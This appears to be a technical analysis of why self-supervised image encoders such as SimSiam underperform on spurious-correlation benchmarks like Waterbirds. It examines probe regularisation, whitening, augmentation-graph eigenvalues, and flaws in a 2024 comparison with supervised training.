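SimSiam's failure has two plausible explanations. The correlation may have kept the encoder from learning the bird's features, because the background was enough to match two views of the same photograph. Or 4,795 photographs may be too few for an encoder to learn what distinguishes waterbirds from landbirds, even without the correlation.

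The best evidence for suppression is how well the same encoder represents the background. The workshop version reports that a linear classifier identified the background with 87.4% accuracy, against 56.2% for the bird, so SimSiam had clearly learned something from those photographs. The low bird accuracy doesn't seem to be due only to the classifier being linear, since a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each image the most common label among the five most similar ones, scored 53.4% on average.

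But this evidence fits the other explanation almost as well. An encoder needs little more than colour and coarse texture to tell a lake from a forest, but distinguishing a gull from a crow requires shape and detail, often from a small part of the picture. A few thousand images could be enough to learn the first distinction but not the second.

Three results favour the second explanation:

- Labels did not rescue the supervised encoder. Its loss penalised errors on the minority groups, and it still ended up below chance on its worst group.
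- Kirichenko and colleagues got only 53.9% on the worst group after refitting the last layer of a supervised network trained on Waterbirds from random weights.
- Resampling the groups before SimSiam training, so that the background no longer predicted the bird, did not bring the worst group clearly above chance in the 2022 experiments.

None of these is conclusive. A supervised network can memorise 240 minority images without learning a general bird feature, so the correlation may also contribute to its failure. Resampling either discards most of the data, which worsens the shortage of images, or repeats the same few rare photographs, which leaves the shortage in place.

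Researchers who work on the problem have also treated Waterbirds as too small. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Making Self-supervised Learning Robust to Spurious Correlation via Learning-speed Aware Sampling*, left it out of their experiments because self-supervised methods need large amounts of data. They used CelebA, a corrupted version of CIFAR-10 and a collection of 377,110 chest X-rays instead. (They fitted their linear classifiers on the same biased data as the encoders, so their scores can't be added to the comparison here.)

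Too little data looks like a better explanation than suppression for most of the failure, though suppression may contribute. Training SimSiam on 4,795 pasted birds with randomly chosen backgrounds could separate the two explanations. If the bird still could not be read from the encoder's features, the correlation could not be the cause, whereas a readable bird would provide the evidence for suppression that is currently missing.

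### Problems with the design

The same control is missing from the whole comparison. Self-supervised training may need more images than supervised training even when the data contain no spurious correlation, and in that case the supervised encoder would win on a small dataset anyway. What the correlation adds is the change in the between-model difference when it is introduced:

$$\Delta_{\text{correlated}}-\Delta_{\text{uncorrelated}}$$

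with the same number of images in both conditions. The published table contains only the first term. This matters most for MetaShift, where the 2022 encoder was about equally poor at reading the animal and the setting, which looks more like an encoder that learned little of anything than one that learned the wrong feature. Hamidieh and colleagues themselves list the small size of the datasets as a limitation.

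The comparison can show which encoder keeps more of the core feature, but not why labels help the supervised encoder keep more. The labels may counteract the spurious correlation, or they may just make hair, digits and animals easier to learn in general. Comparing the encoders on uncorrelated data would also help distinguish these explanations.

Leaving out colour distortion also affects SimSiam, and the effect probably differs between datasets. On Colored MNIST, the distortion would give the two views of a digit different colours, which would directly train SimSiam to ignore colour, the spurious feature. Leaving it out therefore makes the test stricter.

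The omission may be a handicap with ordinary photographs. Chen and colleagues, who introduced SimCLR, observed that crops of one photograph tend to share a similar mix of colours, so a network can match them by colour alone unless the augmentation distorts it. *Understanding Self-supervised Contrastive Learning through Supervised Objectives* (2025) later compared SimCLR's usual augmentations with versions that left out colour distortion or blur, and the usual set gave the highest accuracy. This is a particular concern for Waterbirds, because an encoder could match crops by the blue of the water or the green of the forest. Neither result is for SimSiam on Waterbirds, so the size of the handicap is unknown.

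The comparison may also depend on how much tuning each encoder received. The accuracy losses that Joshi and colleagues traced to poor settings were larger than any difference in the table, and Hamidieh and colleagues do not report these settings for supervised training. The workshop version used minority-group labels in the validation data to help choose only the layers and pruning rates of the modified SimSiam encoders, settings that plain SimSiam does not have. There is no sign that tuning favoured either side of the comparison, but the possibility cannot be ruled out.

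The paper also gives little information about variation between training runs. It reports a spread for the SimSiam baseline without making clear whether it comes from different random seeds, and reports none for supervised training. Repeating the training would probably not reverse differences of 36 or 41 points, but it could easily change the sign of the difference on CelebA.

Varying the strength of the probe's regularisation moved SimSiam's average on Waterbirds only between 50.5% and 52.0%, so that setting is unlikely to explain the poor result. Some other problem with the probe, rather than the encoder, could still explain it.

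### Work from 2025 and 2026

Later papers add related results, but each changes at least one essential part of the comparison.

Nicollier, Pic and colleagues (2026) come closest to measuring this difference in *Unbiased Open World Regularization for Fair Self-Supervised Learning*. They compare supervised training with a self-supervised baseline that gives views of the same image similar representations while spreading the representations evenly over a sphere. After training, they freeze each encoder and fit a logistic regression on its representations.

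Their measure of bias is the *equalized-odds disparity*, which is large when a classifier treats images of the same class differently depending on the spurious feature. On Waterbirds, for example, it rises if the classifier recognises waterbirds more often over water than over land. Lower is better, and the baseline scores are:

| Task | Supervised: accuracy | Supervised: disparity | Self-supervised: accuracy | Self-supervised: disparity |
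|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, "attractive" label | 82.4% | 21.4 | 80.1% | 31.4 |
| CelebA, "big nose" label | 84.4% | 24.6 | 82.2% | 27.0 |
| Waterbirds | 83.8% | 33.8 | 73.4% | 52.6 |

The supervised encoder has higher accuracy and lower disparity on all three tasks. The difference in disparity for "big nose" is too small to distinguish from variation between runs, because the supervised score has a standard deviation of 6.2 points. The other two differences in disparity are well outside the reported variation.

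These results point in the same direction as most of the 2024 table and extend it to a different self-supervised method. They are not a replication, because training from random weights appears only in a separate CelebA experiment, the CelebA tasks are different, and the paper does not report worst-group accuracy. Like the within-model gap, disparity is zero for a classifier that guesses on every image. This weakness doesn't affect the ranking here, because the encoder with less disparity is also more accurate.

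*On the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Self-Supervised Learning* (2025) reports that SimCLR reaches 76.2% average accuracy and 19.2% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds. A masked autoencoder, which learns by reconstructing hidden parts of an image, reaches 74.9% and 17.6%. The gap between average and worst-group accuracy is about 57 points for both methods, compared with 2.4 points for SimSiam in the 2024 study.

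The paper doesn't test a supervised encoder the same way, so it can't show whether these encoders are far worse. It also describes no balanced probe set, and a probe fitted on biased data would produce a large gap even with a good encoder. The averages are less impressive than they look. If they come from the standard test split, with every image counted once, calling every bird a landbird would score 77.8%.

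Yadav and colleagues use a contrastive training stage on both Waterbirds and MetaShift, but every encoder starts from ImageNet weights and then trains further with class and group labels. Their 92.5% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds is therefore weak evidence of what an encoder can learn from biased photographs alone. The 2024 table is still the main evidence on that question. Colored MNIST and Spurious CIFAR-10 are the two datasets in the table where the supervised lead is large and SimSiam has clearly learned the core feature to some degree.

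## How much of the error comes from the probe and not the encoder?

A worst-group score can be low because the encoder lacks the core feature or because the probe gives that feature too little weight. A new probe is enough to fix the second problem, but the first requires a new encoder. Both problems could be lowering the 2024 worst-group scores for SimSiam.

### Splitting a drop in accuracy

Shi, Torr and colleagues (2022), in *How Robust Is Unsupervised Representation Learning to Distribution Shift?*, separate the two by fitting two probes on the same frozen encoder $f$. They fit one probe, $c_i$, on data with the same correlation as the encoder's training data. They fit the other, $c_o$, on a small amount of shifted data, which in their synthetic tests means data without the correlation. With $\mathrm{acc}_i$ for accuracy on the original kind of test data and $\mathrm{acc}_o$ for accuracy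 on the shifted kind, they define

$$b=\mathrm{acc}_o(f,c_o)-\mathrm{acc}_o(f,c_i),\qquad s=\mathrm{acc}_i(f,c_i)-\mathrm{acc}_o(f,c_o)$$

The *linear head bias* $b$ is the accuracy that a new probe recovers, and the *shift sensitivity* $s$ is the rest of the drop. Their sum is $\mathrm{acc}_i(f,c_i)-\mathrm{acc}_o(f,c_i)$, the total accuracy lost by applying the original classifier to the shifted data.

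One of their datasets joins a handwritten digit to a small photograph. A 0 always comes with a car and a 1 with a plane in the original data, but the pairing is random in the shifted data. The figures below are for recognising the photograph, where chance is 50%. The first two rows follow from the published values of $b$ and $s$.

| | SimSiam | Supervised |
|---|---|---|
| Original test data, original probe | 99.9% | 99.1% |
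| Shifted test data, original probe | 52.2% | 50.7% |
| Shifted test data, new probe | 87.8% | 51.5% |
| Linear head bias $b$ | 35.6 | 0.8 |
| Shift sensitivity $s$ | 12.1 | 47.6 |

The total drop is almost the same for both encoders, 47.7 points for SimSiam and 48.4 for the supervised network, and both look equally useless with the original probe. The SimSiam encoder still represented the photograph, but its original probe relied on the digit. By contrast, a new probe recovers almost no information about the photograph from the supervised encoder. The correlation here is perfect, so supervised training had no minority images to learn from. Shi and colleagues point out that an earlier study of contrastive methods under extreme correlations reached the opposite conclusion to theirs without accounting for the probe's bias.

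The formulas separate probe error from encoder error only approximately, because $s$ compares an easy task, in which the probe may use the digit, with a harder one in which only the photograph helps. Even an encoder trained on unbiased data would probably score somewhat below 99.9% on the photographs, so part of SimSiam's 12.1 points comes from the difficulty of telling small cars from small planes.

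Like the within-model gap, shift sensitivity can also be low because the encoder is poor everywhere, so a low value does not always mean a better encoder. On the FMoW satellite images, the supervised encoder had the best worst-group accuracy with a new probe (35.6%, against 27.8% for SimSiam) but also a much higher shift sensitivity (37.7 against 4.6).

A third problem, which matters more for comparing SimSiam with supervised training, is that $b$ covers only the error that comes from fitting the probe on biased data. Any error the new probe makes because it had too few images or a badly chosen penalty counts towards $s$ and looks like encoder error. Hamidieh and colleagues used balanced probe sets for their main comparison, so their table leaves out the error from biased probe data, which last-layer retraining removes from supervised networks, but it can still include error from too few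 images or a badly chosen penalty.

### Why a probe can neglect a feature that is there

Probes are usually trained with a penalty on large weights, which affects some features more than others. To see why, we can describe the representation by its principal directions, whose coordinates are uncorrelated. Let $z_k$ be an image's centred coordinate along direction $k$ and $\lambda_k$ the variance of that coordinate. A probe with weights $w_k$ gives each image the score $\sum_k w_k z_k$ plus a constant.

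The weight $w_k$ alone doesn't show how much direction $k$ matters, because a large weight on a coordinate that barely varies does little. Its influence on the score is

$$v_k=w_k\sqrt{\lambda_k}$$

whose size is the standard deviation that direction $k$ contributes. The usual L2 penalty is the sum of squared weights, and in terms of influence it becomes

$$\|w\|^2=\sum_k w_k^2=\sum_k\frac{v_k^2}{\lambda_k}$$

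The same influence on the probe's output incurs a larger weight penalty along a direction with less variance. If the background has variance 4 and the bird has variance 0.04, one unit of influence adds 0.25 to the penalty through the background and 25 through the bird, a hundred times as much.

A small example shows how large this effect can be. Suppose the encoder represents both the bird and the background perfectly, with variance 0.04 for the bird and 4 for the background. The two classes are equally common, and the background matches the bird in 95% of the probe's training images. We fit a linear probe to labels of +1 and −1 by minimising the mean squared error plus $0.1\,\|w\|^2$. Because the bird and the background are correlated, they aren't exactly principal directions, but the same formula gives the penalty with their own variances in place of $\lambda_k$.

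Without the penalty, the probe would use the bird alone and make no errors, but with it, the bird has an influence of 0.08 and the background 0.81. A waterbird on land scores 0.08 − 0.81 = −0.73, so the probe gets every minority image wrong, even though the encoder has kept the information needed to classify them all correctly.

With the same penalty, a probe trained on a balanced set gives the background no weight and classifies all four groups correctly, with the bird's influence at 0.29. But balancing removes only the class's correlation with the feature that defines the groups. Representations also vary in other ways, such as with lighting and viewpoint. In a set of 224 images, an irrelevant direction typically has a correlation of about 0.07 with the class by chance. If that direction has variance 4, the penalty barely reduces its influence but cuts the bird's by 71%. A balanced probe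 can therefore still give too little weight to a bird feature with low variance.

Dropping the penalty doesn't necessarily remove the preference. When some linear rule classifies every training image correctly, logistic regression trained by gradient descent approaches the *max-margin classifier*. This is the rule with the smallest $\|w\|^2$ among those that put every training image at least a fixed distance on the right side, so it minimises the same sum $\sum_k v_k^2/\lambda_k$. It must classify the rare images correctly, but with many features it can do so by fitting quirks of those particular images, and still classify the rest by background, which adds little to the sum.

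Stopping training early has a similar effect. Wadia, Duckworth and colleagues (2020) work this out for a linear model with squared error in *Whitening and Second Order Optimization Both Make Information in the Dataset Unusable*. By time $t$, the weight along direction $k$ has moved a fraction $1-e^{-\lambda_k t}$ of the way to its final value, where $\lambda_k$ is the variance along that direction. At $t=1$, the weight has moved 98% of the way if the variance is 4 and 4% of the way if it is 0.04.

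Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, used a probe to predict the positions of people and animals in drawn scenes from the features of a large network with random weights. With a fixed penalty, the probe explained 33% of the variance in position. When they chose the penalty by cross-validation, which tests each candidate on held-out images, it explained 66%. They attribute the lower figure to the low variance of the random network's features. Using the same fixed penalty for two encoders can therefore lower one's score more than the other's.

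The random network also shows that a probe can do fairly well on an encoder that has learned nothing. The 2024 comparison does not include an encoder with random weights, which would provide a baseline for judging the Colored MNIST scores, such as SimSiam's seemingly respectable 80.7%.

Kutluozen and colleagues also estimated that, on CelebA, the 40 labelled attributes together account for 17% of the variance in pretrained DINOv3, a large self-supervised encoder, and 19% in pretrained CLIP, which learns from images with captions. Hair colour is one of those attributes, so it can't account for more than that.

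### What whitening changes

Whitening divides each principal coordinate by its standard deviation, $\tilde z_k=z_k/\sqrt{\lambda_k}$, so that every direction has variance 1. The weight on $\tilde z_k$ is then $v_k$, and the penalty becomes $\sum_k v_k^2$, which is the same for one unit of influence along any direction.

This is more thorough than standardising, which gives each output of the encoder variance 1 but leaves the outputs correlated. In the example with a 95% match and a penalty of 0.1, the results are:

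| Preparation of the features | Influence of bird | Influence of background | Score of a waterbird on land |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.08 | 0.81 | −0.73 (wrong) |
| Standardising | 0.73 | 0.23 | +0.50 (right) |
| Whitening | 0.91 | 0 | +0.91 (right) |

The result of exactly zero depends on a perfect bird feature. If that feature is noisy, the background contains information about the training labels that the bird feature lacks, and a whitened probe fitted on biased data will use it. The 2026 proposal to whiten representations before fitting a probe, mentioned earlier with last-layer retraining, includes a theorem for this case in a synthetic model. The theorem implies that with a 95% match between bird and background, and noise that doubles the variance of both features, the bird feature has only 1.3 times as much influence as the background.

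The same researchers tested whitening on Waterbirds and CelebA. They fine-tuned a ResNet-50 with ImageNet weights on the biased training data, using labels, and fitted a logistic regression with an L2 penalty on its last representation. They weighted the two classes equally in the fit but did not balance the groups. For each way of preparing the features, they chose the penalty strength from 24 values by class-balanced accuracy on validation data that also contained the spurious correlation. The procedure used no group labels, and they repeated it with ten random seeds.

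On Waterbirds, whitening raised worst-group accuracy by 13.5 points over no preparation and by 23.6 points over standardising. Standardising was about 10 points worse than no preparation, which is unexpected given the two-feature example. On CelebA, whitening also beat both alternatives by a statistically significant margin. The fitted classifiers lined up with the directions of largest variance without preparation, and with directions of much smaller variance after whitening, as the penalty formula predicts. The encoder was the same throughout, so the entire 13.5-point gain on Waterbirds comes from the probe.

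An appendix repeats the test, using three seeds, with a vision transformer that starts from DINO, a self-supervised method. The results were similar, except that standardising did about as well as whitening on CelebA. The researchers also fine-tuned this network with bird or hair labels, for 120 epochs on Waterbirds and 60 on CelebA, so the experiment doesn't test whether whitening recovers features in a purely self-supervised encoder.

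The results with group-balanced probes are more relevant to the 2024 comparison. Whitening the features before deep feature reweighting still raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, but the change on CelebA was not significant. So a balanced probe can also get lower accuracy than the features allow. However, the researchers' validation split had only 13 waterbirds on land, compared with 133 in the standard split, so each balanced sample had about 50 images if none appeared twice. The benefit of whitening may be smaller with more data.

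Whitening also assumes that the spurious feature is the one with large variance. On a text benchmark where the spurious feature is the presence of a negation word, whitening made no significant difference to the ordinary probe. The researchers suggest that negation may not be a simple feature in this benchmark, and that a classifier may sometimes need it.

### When features outnumber images

Whitening stretches every low-variance direction, including those that contain only noise. The trouble is worst when the number of noise features $q$ is close to the number of images $n$. Some directions then have almost no variance in the sample, and dividing by nearly zero makes them enormous. In the synthetic model, for $q>n$, the squared size of the noise weights grows with

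$$\frac{\psi}{\psi-1},\qquad \psi=\frac{q}{n}$$

The factor is 2 when there are twice as many noise features as images, 6 when there are 1.2 times as many, and 21 when there are 1.05 times as many. In simulations with 1,000 images, plain whitening did badly when there were as many noise features as images. Correcting the variance estimates by pulling extreme values towards the middle can reduce this problem, but on the real image benchmarks the advantage over plain whitening was not significant.

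Wadia and colleagues warn more broadly that whitening can harm generalisation. Their argument covers any model trained by gradient descent whose first layer connects to all inputs and starts with random weights that favour no direction. Such a model learns from its inputs only through the inner products between pairs of training examples. If there are no more examples than features, whitening makes every pair of different examples orthogonal, so the inner products no longer reflect which examples are similar. The model can then generalise only by interpolating between training examples. Wadia and colleagues expect little harm when there are far more examples than features.

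That warning applies to a balanced Waterbirds probe, which has 224 training images, fewer than the 512 outputs of a ResNet-18. Whitening needs no labels, so the variances can be estimated from all 4,795 training images and the balanced images used only for the probe. But the warning doesn't always hold. In the tests with deep feature reweighting, the researchers whitened each small balanced sample separately, with 2,048 features, and accuracy on Waterbirds still improved.

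### The penalty and SimSiam's scores

Hamidieh and colleagues varied the penalty directly. They fitted balanced probes on their SimSiam encoders with no penalty, with an L1 penalty on the absolute size of the weights, and with an L2 penalty. The last column takes the supervised score from their main comparison and subtracts the best of the three SimSiam scores:

| Dataset | Worst group, no penalty | Worst group, L1 | Worst group, L2 | Supervised lead over the best |
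|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 66.1% | 77.5% | 76.7% | +4.2 |
| Colored MNIST | 76.3% | 78.9% | 81.3% | +13.6 |
| MetaShift | 41.8% | 48.1% | 45.6% | +35.4 |
| Spurious CIFAR-10 | 41.1% | 45.1% | 49.0% | +30.6 |
| Waterbirds | 47.4% | 47.5% | 47.2% | −6.4 |

On CelebA, switching the probe to an L1 penalty raised the self-supervised encoder's worst-group accuracy by 11.4 points, from 66.1% to 77.5%. Average accuracy rose only from 78.5% to 81.9%, so the gap between average and worst-group accuracy shrank from 12.4 points to 4.4. About two thirds of the original gap therefore came from the probe. The main comparison already includes this improvement, since its 77.5% equals the L1 score. But Hamidieh and colleagues do not publish the same breakdown for the supervised encoder, and its 4.2-point lead is too small to interpret when a probe setting can change one encoder's score by 11 points.

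A penalty helps on the balanced CelebA set, even though it favors large variance, because the set is small. It has 4 × 1,387 = 5,548 images for 2,048 features, or fewer than three images per feature, so a probe without a penalty can fit noise. Here that evidently did more harm than favoring large variance. Hamidieh and colleagues offer a similar explanation, that minority images add to the probe's variance and a penalty reduces it.

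On MetaShift and Spurious CIFAR-10, the better penalty raises SimSiam's worst-group accuracy by 6 to 8 points. The supervised encoder still leads by more than 30 points on both, even though choosing the best of three test scores slightly overstates SimSiam's accuracy. No plausible choice of penalty explains a gap that large. On MetaShift, even SimSiam's best score is below chance, so most of the error there probably comes from the encoder.

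On Waterbirds, by contrast, worst-group accuracy stays near 47% whatever the penalty, and average accuracy hardly changes. The simplest explanation is that the encoder has no usable bird feature, so a better probe would not help. Another result in the same paper supports this. A linear probe on a SimSiam encoder pretrained on ImageNet reaches 79.3% on the worst Waterbirds group, so the probe can evidently classify the birds when the encoder represents them well.

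Both probes could still have missed a faint bird feature. With a penalty, the probe may ignore directions of small variance, and without one, 224 images are too few to pick out the right direction among 512. The two probes could therefore do about equally badly for opposite reasons. The nearest-neighbour score of 53.4% from the 2022 experiments can't rule this out, because distances between representations also depend mostly on the directions with large variance.

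A larger balanced probe set could show how much of the error comes from the probe. Such a set is easy to make for Waterbirds because its images are composites. Researchers could paste the birds from the training split onto thousands of new backgrounds, half land and half water for each kind of bird, and refit the probe with the encoder frozen. If worst-group accuracy stayed near 50%, the probe would probably account for little of the error.

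## Why can augmentation make an encoder favour the spurious feature?

No probe can recover a feature that the encoder has dropped. Augmentation is a common explanation for why an encoder trained without labels might drop the bird and keep the background. Self-supervised training rewards the encoder for giving similar outputs to two views of one photograph, so it favours whatever the views have in common. Two random crops of a Waterbirds image will usually both show some of the background, but often only one shows enough of the bird to identify it.

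### The augmentation graph

HaoChen, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Provable Guarantees for Self-Supervised Deep Learning with Spectral Contrastive Loss*, put this idea into mathematical form. They treat every possible view of every possible image as a node in a graph. The weight of the edge between views $x$ and $x'$ is the probability of getting that pair by drawing a random image $\bar x$ and augmenting it twice:

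$$w_{xx'}=\mathbb{E}_{\bar x}\left[\mathcal{A}(x\mid\bar x)\,\mathcal{A}(x'\mid\bar x)\right]$$

Here $\mathcal{A}(x\mid\bar x)$ is the probability that augmentation turns $\bar x$ into $x$. The weight between a crop of a cat and a crop of a dog is close to zero, because hardly any image could produce both. The weight between two close-ups of open water can be positive even if they came from different photographs, because a single photograph could have produced both.

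They pair the graph with the *spectral contrastive loss*:

$$\mathcal{L}(f)=-2\,\mathbb{E}\big[f(x)\cdot f(x^+)\big]+\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x)\cdot f(x^-))^2\big]$$

The views $x$ and $x^+$ come from the same image, while $x^-$ comes from an independently drawn one. The first term pulls the outputs for $x$ and $x^+$ together, and the second pushes the outputs for $x$ and $x^-$ towards being orthogonal. The loss resembles SimCLR's but is easier to analyse. HaoChen and colleagues found that it could match or beat SimCLR and SimSiam, and *Consistency of augmentation graph and network approximability in contrastive learning* (2025) reports a similar result.

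To see what minimises this loss, let $w_x$ be the probability of drawing view $x$, and expand the square in

$$\sum_{x,x'}\left(\frac{w_{xx'}}{\sqrt{w_xw_{x'}}}-\sqrt{w_xw_{x'}}\;f(x)\cdot f(x')\right)^2$$

The first squared term does not depend on $f$, and the other two terms are the two parts of the loss. Training therefore approximates the matrix of normalised edge weights $w_{xx'}/\sqrt{w_xw_{x'}}$ using $k$ dimensions, where $k$ is the number of outputs of $f$. The best approximation keeps only the $k$ eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues.

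Each eigenvector assigns a number to every view, so it acts as a feature. Its eigenvalue measures how closely the feature's values agree between two views of the same image. An encoder that minimises the loss keeps the $k$ features whose values agree most closely.

### Four groups and four eigenvalues

Shen, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Connect, Not Collapse*, worked through a graph with only four nodes to study how classifiers transfer from sketches to photographs. Hamidieh and colleagues adapted it to spurious features. In a Waterbirds version, each group is one node and all four groups are equally common. If one view of an image looks like a waterbird on water, the other view looks like

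- a waterbird on water with probability $\rho$,
- a landbird on water with probability $\alpha$, the *spurious connectivity*,
- a waterbird on land with probability $\beta$, the *invariant connectivity*,
- a landbird on land with probability $\gamma$.

The same pattern holds for the other groups. In the order waterbird on water, landbird on water, waterbird on land, landbird on land, the normalised matrix is

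$$\bar A=\begin{bmatrix}\rho&\alpha&\beta&\gamma\\ \alpha&\rho&\gamma&\beta\\ \beta&\gamma&\rho&\alpha\\ \gamma&\beta&\alpha&\rho\end{bmatrix}$$

The pattern $(1,-1,1,-1)$ separates waterbirds from landbirds. Multiplying the first row by it gives $\rho-\alpha+\beta-\gamma$, and the second row gives the same number with a minus sign. The other rows repeat this, so the pattern is an eigenvector with eigenvalue $\rho+\beta-\alpha-\gamma$. The other three work the same way. The last column uses the invented values $\rho=0.60$, $\alpha=0.25$, $\beta=0.11$ and $\gamma=0.04$:

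| Direction | Pattern | Eigenvalue | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | $(1,1,1,1)$ | $\rho+\alpha+\beta+\gamma$ | 1.00 |
| Background | $(1,1,-1,-1)$ | $\rho+\alpha-\beta-\gamma$ | 0.70 |
| Class | $(1,-1,1,-1)$ | $\rho+\beta-\alpha-\gamma$ | 0.42 |
| Whether bird and background match | $(1,-1,-1,1)$ | $\rho+\gamma-\alpha-\beta$ | 0.28 |

In this example, two views agree on the background with probability $\rho+\alpha=0.85$ and on the bird class with probability $\rho+\beta=0.71$. Each feature's eigenvalue is twice its agreement probability, minus one. The background's eigenvalue therefore exceeds the class's by $2(\alpha-\beta)$, so the background ranks above the class whenever spurious connectivity is higher than invariant connectivity.

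Suppose the encoder has two outputs. It keeps the constant and the background, so it outputs $(1,\ 0.84)$ for both kinds of bird on water and $(1,\ -0.84)$ for both on land, where 0.84 is $\sqrt{0.70}$. No probe on these outputs can distinguish the two kinds of bird. Keeping the background gives a lower loss than keeping the class because the squared error of the approximation is $0.42^2+0.28^2=0.25$ rather than $0.70^2+0.28^2=0.57$.

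### What if the encoder has room for both?

Adding a third output lets a balanced probe classify all four groups correctly, even though the background has the larger eigenvalue. This output equals $\sqrt{0.42} \approx 0.65$ for waterbirds and −0.65 for landbirds.

Shen and colleagues proved a more general result for a harder test, in which the classifier sees labels from only one domain, such as sketches. With $r$ classes and two domains, $r+1$ outputs are enough for low error on the other domain. The theorem requires enough images, $\rho$ greater than both $\alpha$ and $\beta$, and both $\alpha$ and $\beta$ greater than $\gamma$. It does not require $\beta$ to exceed $\alpha$. High spurious connectivity therefore isn't enough to explain a lost class.

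The encoder may have too few dimensions to represent both the background and the bird. A ResNet-18 has 512 outputs, far more than three, but real photographs also vary in far more ways than the four-node graph allows. Every type of shoreline, forest or lighting that two crops share could take up its own direction. HaoChen and colleagues' guarantee requires more than twice as many outputs as the graph has clusters. Several hundred directions would have to agree better between views than the bird does before the encoder would stop representing the bird. Hamidieh and colleagues did not test whether this happens on Waterbirds.

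The correlation itself may matter more. The four-group calculation assumes groups of equal size, so bird and background are uncorrelated. Suppose a view shows the wrong kind of bird 17.6% of the time and, independently, the wrong background 8.2% of the time. With equal groups, this reproduces the four probabilities above to two decimal places. To add the correlation, suppose also that the background matches the bird in 95% of the photographs, with both classes still equally common.

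The leading direction after the constant becomes a blend of background and bird, with an eigenvalue of 0.75, that weights the background 2.6 times as heavily. A linear probe also needs the next direction to classify both minority groups correctly, but its eigenvalue is only 0.10, compared with 0.42 for the class when the groups were equal. The eigenvalue is this low because about 85% of the views that look mismatched now come from photographs where bird and background match, so a mismatch in one view poorly predicts what the other view will show.

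Small eigenvalues also slow training. Simon, Knutins and colleagues (2023), in *On the Stepwise Nature of Self-Supervised Learning*, solved a linear model of Barlow Twins, a method that makes two views' outputs agree while keeping the outputs uncorrelated with one another. The model learns one direction at a time, starting with the largest eigenvalue. Direction $j$ appears at about

$$\tau_j=\frac{-\log\left(s_j(0)^2\lambda_j\right)}{8\lambda_j}$$

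where $s_j(0)$ is its small starting size and $\lambda_j$ is an eigenvalue of the correlation matrix between two views' inputs. If the only inputs are the bird and the background, each coded as +1 or −1, the class takes about 1.7 times as long as the background when groups are equal. At a 95% match, the second direction takes more than 20 times as long as the first. Training that stops in between would leave out most of what distinguishes the minority groups.

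Simon and colleagues saw the same stepwise pattern in ResNets trained with Barlow Twins, SimCLR and a third method, but they did not test SimSiam. Hamidieh and colleagues trained SimSiam on Waterbirds for 800 epochs, or passes through the data. That is longer than usual, but learning may still have been incomplete.

With too few images, chance connections add noise that can mix the class direction with the one below it. In Shen and colleagues' theorem, the number of images needed per group grows with the inverse square of the smaller of $\alpha-\gamma$ and $\beta-\gamma$. In the example, the smaller is $\beta-\gamma=0.07$, and halving it would quadruple the number of images needed.

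The order in which encoders learn features may also matter. In *Mitigating Spurious Features in Contrastive Learning with Spectral Regularization*, Ghanooni, Mustafa and colleagues (2025) traced failures with spurious features to early reliance on the dominant directions of the learned representation. Encouraging a more even spread of eigenvalues made both SimCLR and SimSiam more robust.

Labels would change the graph if they defined the matching pairs, so that any two images of the same class matched. The class would then have an eigenvalue of 1, because both images in a pair would always share it. Any background information that the class doesn't already reveal would have an eigenvalue of 0, however strong the correlation. Ordinary supervised training does not use such pairs, and its encoders do keep the background. But its labels also link waterbirds on water to waterbirds on land, which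 self-supervised training can do only through augmentation.

### The argument about margins

Hamidieh and colleagues also explain how spurious connectivity leads to failure, but through the probe, and their argument contains two errors. They first define $\alpha$ and $\beta$ as above, then swap them in their four-group model, so that $\alpha$ connects groups that share the class. They still assume $\alpha>\beta$, which now means that views agree more often on the class than on the spurious feature, the opposite of what they measured.

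The second error is in a corollary about the max-margin classifier, which separates the classes by the widest possible margin. According to the corollary, this classifier converges to the spurious feature even though that feature gives a smaller margin than the class does. This does not follow, because maximising the margin favours the class.

Correcting the letters gives the background the larger margin, 0.84 against 0.65 in the example. The conclusion still fails if the probe's training data include all four groups. A rule based on the background misclassifies two of them, so it does not separate the classes, and the max-margin classifier uses the class output instead.

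The conclusion does hold if the probe's data contain no minority groups. Leaving out the constant, waterbirds on water are at $(0.84,\ 0.65)$ and landbirds on land are at $(-0.84,\ -0.65)$, so the max-margin weights are proportional to $(0.84,\ 0.65)$. A waterbird on land, at $(-0.84,\ 0.65)$, scores $-0.70+0.42=-0.28$, and the probe classifies it as a landbird. This could explain failures with a heavily biased probe, but not SimSiam's low scores in the 2024 comparison, which used balanced probes.

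### Connectivity in the benchmark images

Hamidieh and colleagues also estimated connectivity on four of their datasets. For each pair of groups, they trained a linear classifier to tell the two groups apart using features from CLIP, the encoder trained on images with captions. They used the classifier's error rate on strongly augmented images as the connectivity. On Waterbirds, the error rate was 25.3% when the groups had the same background but different types of bird, and 11.2% when they had the same type of bird but different backgrounds.

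| Dataset | Spurious connectivity | Invariant connectivity | Neither shared | Spurious ÷ invariant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 31.6% | 8.3% | 6.8% | 3.8 |
| CelebA | 10.4% | 3.7% | 2.8% | 2.8 |
| Waterbirds | 25.3% | 11.2% | 7.8% | 2.3 |
| MetaShift | 16.3% | 13.6% | 5.0% | 1.2 |

Spurious connectivity is higher than invariant connectivity on all four datasets, as the explanation requires. But invariant connectivity is higher than connectivity between groups that share neither feature. If these error rates are a fair guide to $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$, they satisfy the part of Shen and colleagues' condition that involves $\gamma$, which suggests that the class is recoverable.

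The last column poorly predicts where SimSiam fails. When trained from scratch, SimSiam had its highest worst-group accuracy on Colored MNIST, followed by CelebA, Waterbirds and MetaShift, so it did best where relative spurious connectivity was highest. This does not refute the explanation, because there are only four datasets and they differ in size and difficulty, but something other than the ratio must account for most of the variation in accuracy between them.

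The estimates don't separate two possible causes of error. A classifier may confuse two kinds of bird because augmentation has removed the bird, or because birds are harder to tell apart than lakes and forests. The published table gives no error rates on unaugmented images, which would help distinguish these causes.

The choice of classifier can even change which of the two errors is larger. Shen and colleagues, who devised the test, applied it to DomainNet, which includes photographs and sketches of the same kinds of object. With classifiers trained from scratch, the error was 32.9% between classes within a domain and 27.4% between domains within a class. With a fine-tuned CLIP model, the errors were 1.4% and 4.6%. They note that the classifiers trained from scratch had little data and may overestimate connectivity.

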